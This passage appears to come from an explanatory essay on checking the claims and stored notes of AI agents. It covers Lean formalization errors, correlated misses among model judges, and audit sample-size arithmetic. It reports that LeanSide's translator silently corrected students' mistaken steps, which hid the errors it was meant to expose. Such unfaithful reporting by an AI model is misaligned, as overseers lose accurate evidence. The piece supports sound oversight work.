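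In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) ran many of these checks with Claude Code, an assistant from the same company as the model behind the proof. This did little to weaken the evidence, because Claude Code only helped run the programs, and the verdicts came from independently written checkers.

Few claims come with wording that experts have already vetted, so the model usually has to translate the claim for the tool, which then checks the translation. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well-formed, but two judge models accepted only 57.7% as faithful to the original. People reviewed all the rejected translations and confirmed that most were errors.

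One textbook statement was that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions as the agent wrote them but doesn't contain the identity, so the theorem was false even though the code was valid.

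Feedback from the tool can even hide the error it should expose. *LeanSide* (2026) translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 2% of correct steps but 18% of incorrect ones. Often the system had corrected a student's small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, because the Lean code would not compile with it.

Newer models translate much better. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but two other AI systems reviewed them and classified only four as translation errors. The result is less reliable for Opus 5.5 because it was one of the reviewers.

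Using two translators doesn't remove the problem if both read the claim in the same way. *FCP* (2026) reports an example from a system that checks programs against formal versions of their requirements. A gift card had a $500 limit and gave a $5 bonus on loads of $100 or more, and the program had to refuse any load that would exceed the limit. Read literally, the rule allows a load of $495.01, because the total exceeds $500 only when the bonus is included. Two independent translators and all three models tested counted the bonus as part of the load. In three cases, the system certified refusing that load as correct, even though the refusal breaks the literal rule. An extra safeguard removed these false certificates, but it also withheld 12 of the 87 correct ones.

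Running code has the same weakness. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, the computer ran every test correctly, but even in the better arrangement the tests missed three-quarters of the faults, because a model had chosen what to test and what result to expect.

Database queries and sensor readings need less translation, but the model still chooses which database or sensor to use. Suppose the shop has moved to MySQL and left its old PostgreSQL server running for a month as a backup. If the assistant queries the old server, it gets an accurate reply but draws the wrong conclusion. A developer could prevent this by hard-coding the live server's address in the checking software instead of letting the assistant choose it. The query takes a fraction of a second, but giving the software access to the live database creates a security risk.

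### Outcomes that arrive later

A failed build or a settled forecast gives evidence that the agent didn't choose. How much it reveals about a belief depends on how much the probability of that result would change if the belief were false. If the nightly backup with pg_dump succeeds, the server it copied almost certainly runs PostgreSQL, because pg_dump can't copy a MySQL database. A simple sales report might succeed 95% of the time on PostgreSQL and 90% on MySQL. Its success would multiply the odds of PostgreSQL by 0.95/0.90, or 1.06, raising the assistant's confidence from 60% to only 61%.

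Many beliefs are never tested by an outcome, which can distort a team's picture of its agent. Suppose 50 of the assistant's notes about software are false and so are 50 of its notes about customers. If 80% of the false software notes eventually cause a visible failure but only 4% of the false customer notes do, the team will discover 40 false notes about software and 2 about customers. In the team's records, the assistant will look unreliable about software and reliable about customers. Once the team has fixed these errors, 48 of the 58 that remain will be about customers.

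Scientific agents face the same shortage on a larger scale. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) points out that Google DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold has predicted 200 million structures, far more than laboratories can test. One study compared predictions with experiments for 74 structures from one family of receptors. The overall shapes were accurate, but the predicted positions of the molecules that bind to the receptors were often wrong.

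Outcomes can also come too late to prevent harm. If the assistant wrongly believes that nobody uses the old server, the first clear evidence may come after someone has deleted it.

### The arithmetic of a human audit

A person can check some of the claims directly, without waiting for an outcome. The claims that all the checkers accept need this most, because no disagreement will draw attention to them. On three of the datasets in Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted in their outputs were false, after correction for a tendency to answer "Yes". Half the claims in those tests were false by design, so the figure for an agent's notes would probably be lower.

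Suppose the assistant and its checker agree on 5,000 notes. A developer picks 100 at random, compares each with the server, contract or email it describes, and finds nine errors. The best estimate of the error rate is 9%, but another sample could give a different count. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.2%, where nine or more errors would turn up only 2.5% of the time, to 16.4%, where nine or fewer would be equally rare. The 5,000 notes could therefore plausibly include 210 to 820 false ones. Narrowing the interval to about two percentage points on either side of 9% would take nearly 800 checks.

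Rare errors need larger samples just to appear at all. If a share *q* of the notes is false and the auditor catches a share *s* of the false notes checked, the chance of finding no error in *n* random checks is (1 − *qs*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to fall to 5%, which requires

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *qs*).

| True error rate | Checks needed if the auditor catches every error | Checks needed if the auditor catches half |
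|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,197 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

A perfect auditor would need about 50 hours to rule out an error rate of 0.5%, at five minutes per check. A shop might reasonably do that once a year, but not after every session.

Zhang and colleagues carried out a small audit of this type. An expert reviewed 70 translations that both judge models had accepted and found 67 of them faithful (95.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 88.1% to 98.5%). This is good evidence that translations accepted by both judges were usually faithful, but up to about one in eight could still have been wrong.

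Human reviewers make mistakes too. In another of their audits, any two of the three reviewers, who didn't know the judges' verdicts, agreed on between 76% and 91% of cases. Most of the human reviewers also approved two other translations in which an AI reviewer pointed out errors that Lean confirmed. One of these translations omitted a condition without which the theorem was false.

### Auditors who rely on the same models

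An auditor with 600 notes to check may want a language model's help. Zhang and colleagues used a pair of AI systems as reviewers. Of 57 translations in which most human reviewers had found an error, the pair classified 47 as errors and missed about one in six. If the missed errors were a random selection, an audit could compensate with a larger sample, which at a true error rate of 0.5% would mean 725 checks instead of 598.

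An auditor's model may miss the assistant's errors because it finds the same false claims plausible. If 9% of the agreed notes are false and the model catches only a tenth of those, the audit will report an error rate of about 0.9%, and a larger sample will only make that wrong figure look more precise. To avoid this, auditors can use a model to locate the relevant contract or configuration file, then read the document themselves before seeing any model's verdict. This takes longer, but it provides the independent evidence that the audit is meant to supply.

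Marchal and colleagues warn that human critical review of AI agents could become obsolete as agents take over more of the work of producing knowledge. A person who approves whatever an assistant recommends adds no new evidence.

### Random and targeted checks

A limited audit finds more errors if it starts with the most doubtful claims. When Gorbett and colleagues ranked agreed claims by margin of acceptance, narrowest first, 23.2% of the top 10% were false, compared with 10.2% of claims picked at random. At those rates, a developer who could check only 100 of 1,000 agreed notes would find about 23 errors by starting with the narrowest margins and about 10 by choosing notes at random.

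The targeted audit still leaves 79 errors, probably including the ones both models accepted most confidently. Its 23% also can't be used to estimate the error rate in the rest of the store. Random checks find fewer errors, but every note has the same chance of being checked, including those nobody doubted.

A checker's flags also become less informative as the agent improves. Zhang and colleagues consider a judge that wrongly rejects 10% of good outputs and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 30% of an agent's outputs are bad, 79% of the judge's rejections are real errors. If only 1% are bad, that share falls to 8%. An auditor who reviews only rejected claims would then spend most of the time on false alarms.

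Mo recommends reviewing random samples together with flagged items. With 100 checks, a developer might use 50 on the most doubtful notes and 50 on random ones. Only the random half can be used to estimate the error rate, and 50 checks give a wide interval. A shop that mainly wants to clean up its notes should check more of the doubtful ones, while a shop deciding whether to trust the assistant with a new task should check more random ones.

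### Are layers of imperfect checks enough?

Many engineers would accept several imperfect checks in a row. Mo proposes automatic checks for all results, human sampling for some and full review only for high-stakes claims. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) describes a useful automatic check, which compares tests and programs that a model has written independently and discards tests that don't fit the agreed behaviour. In a sample of 100 invalid tests, the most common fault was requiring behaviour that nobody had asked for (28 tests). A separately written program would probably fail such a test, so the comparison can catch the fault even when the right answer isn't known.

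Layering checks works well when their errors are independent. Suppose a belief store receives 100 false claims and each check lets 20% of false claims through. Three independent checks would let through 0.8 of a claim on average. But suppose five of the 100 are so plausible that every model accepts them. If each check still lets through 20 in total, it misses 15 of the other 95, or 15.8%. Even if errors on those 95 are independent, three checks let through 5.4 false claims on average, and ten let through 5.0. The seven extra checks remove only about 0.4 of a claim, while adding one check against outside records that catches half of the false claims reaching it would reduce the 5.4 to 2.7.

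Critics of the layered approach argue that models can't settle how good other models' judgements are. *Pramana* (2026) calls the problem a measurement regress. Measuring a judge's accuracy requires correct answers, and if these come from a stronger judge, someone has to measure that judge's accuracy too. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes using one AI system to attack another's economic proofs. Surviving the attack is evidence for a proof but doesn't certify it, because, as the paper acknowledges, a flawed step that both systems accept would go undetected.

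A developer can't check every note, and a sensor can be faulty or in the wrong place. Requiring outside evidence for every belief would also make the assistant useless for most of its work, where an occasional false note, such as one about a customer's preferred delivery day, does little harm.

The engineers are right about most everyday decisions, because layers of models can reduce the number of false claims. But the critics are right that these layers can't show whether five or fifty false claims remain, since the models agree on the errors that survive. The shop can estimate that number by auditing a modest random sample of the stored claims, then decide which uses can tolerate the remaining errors. An average error rate is not enough to justify an action that nobody can undo. Before deleting the old database server, for example, someone should check directly that no live system still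 connects to it.
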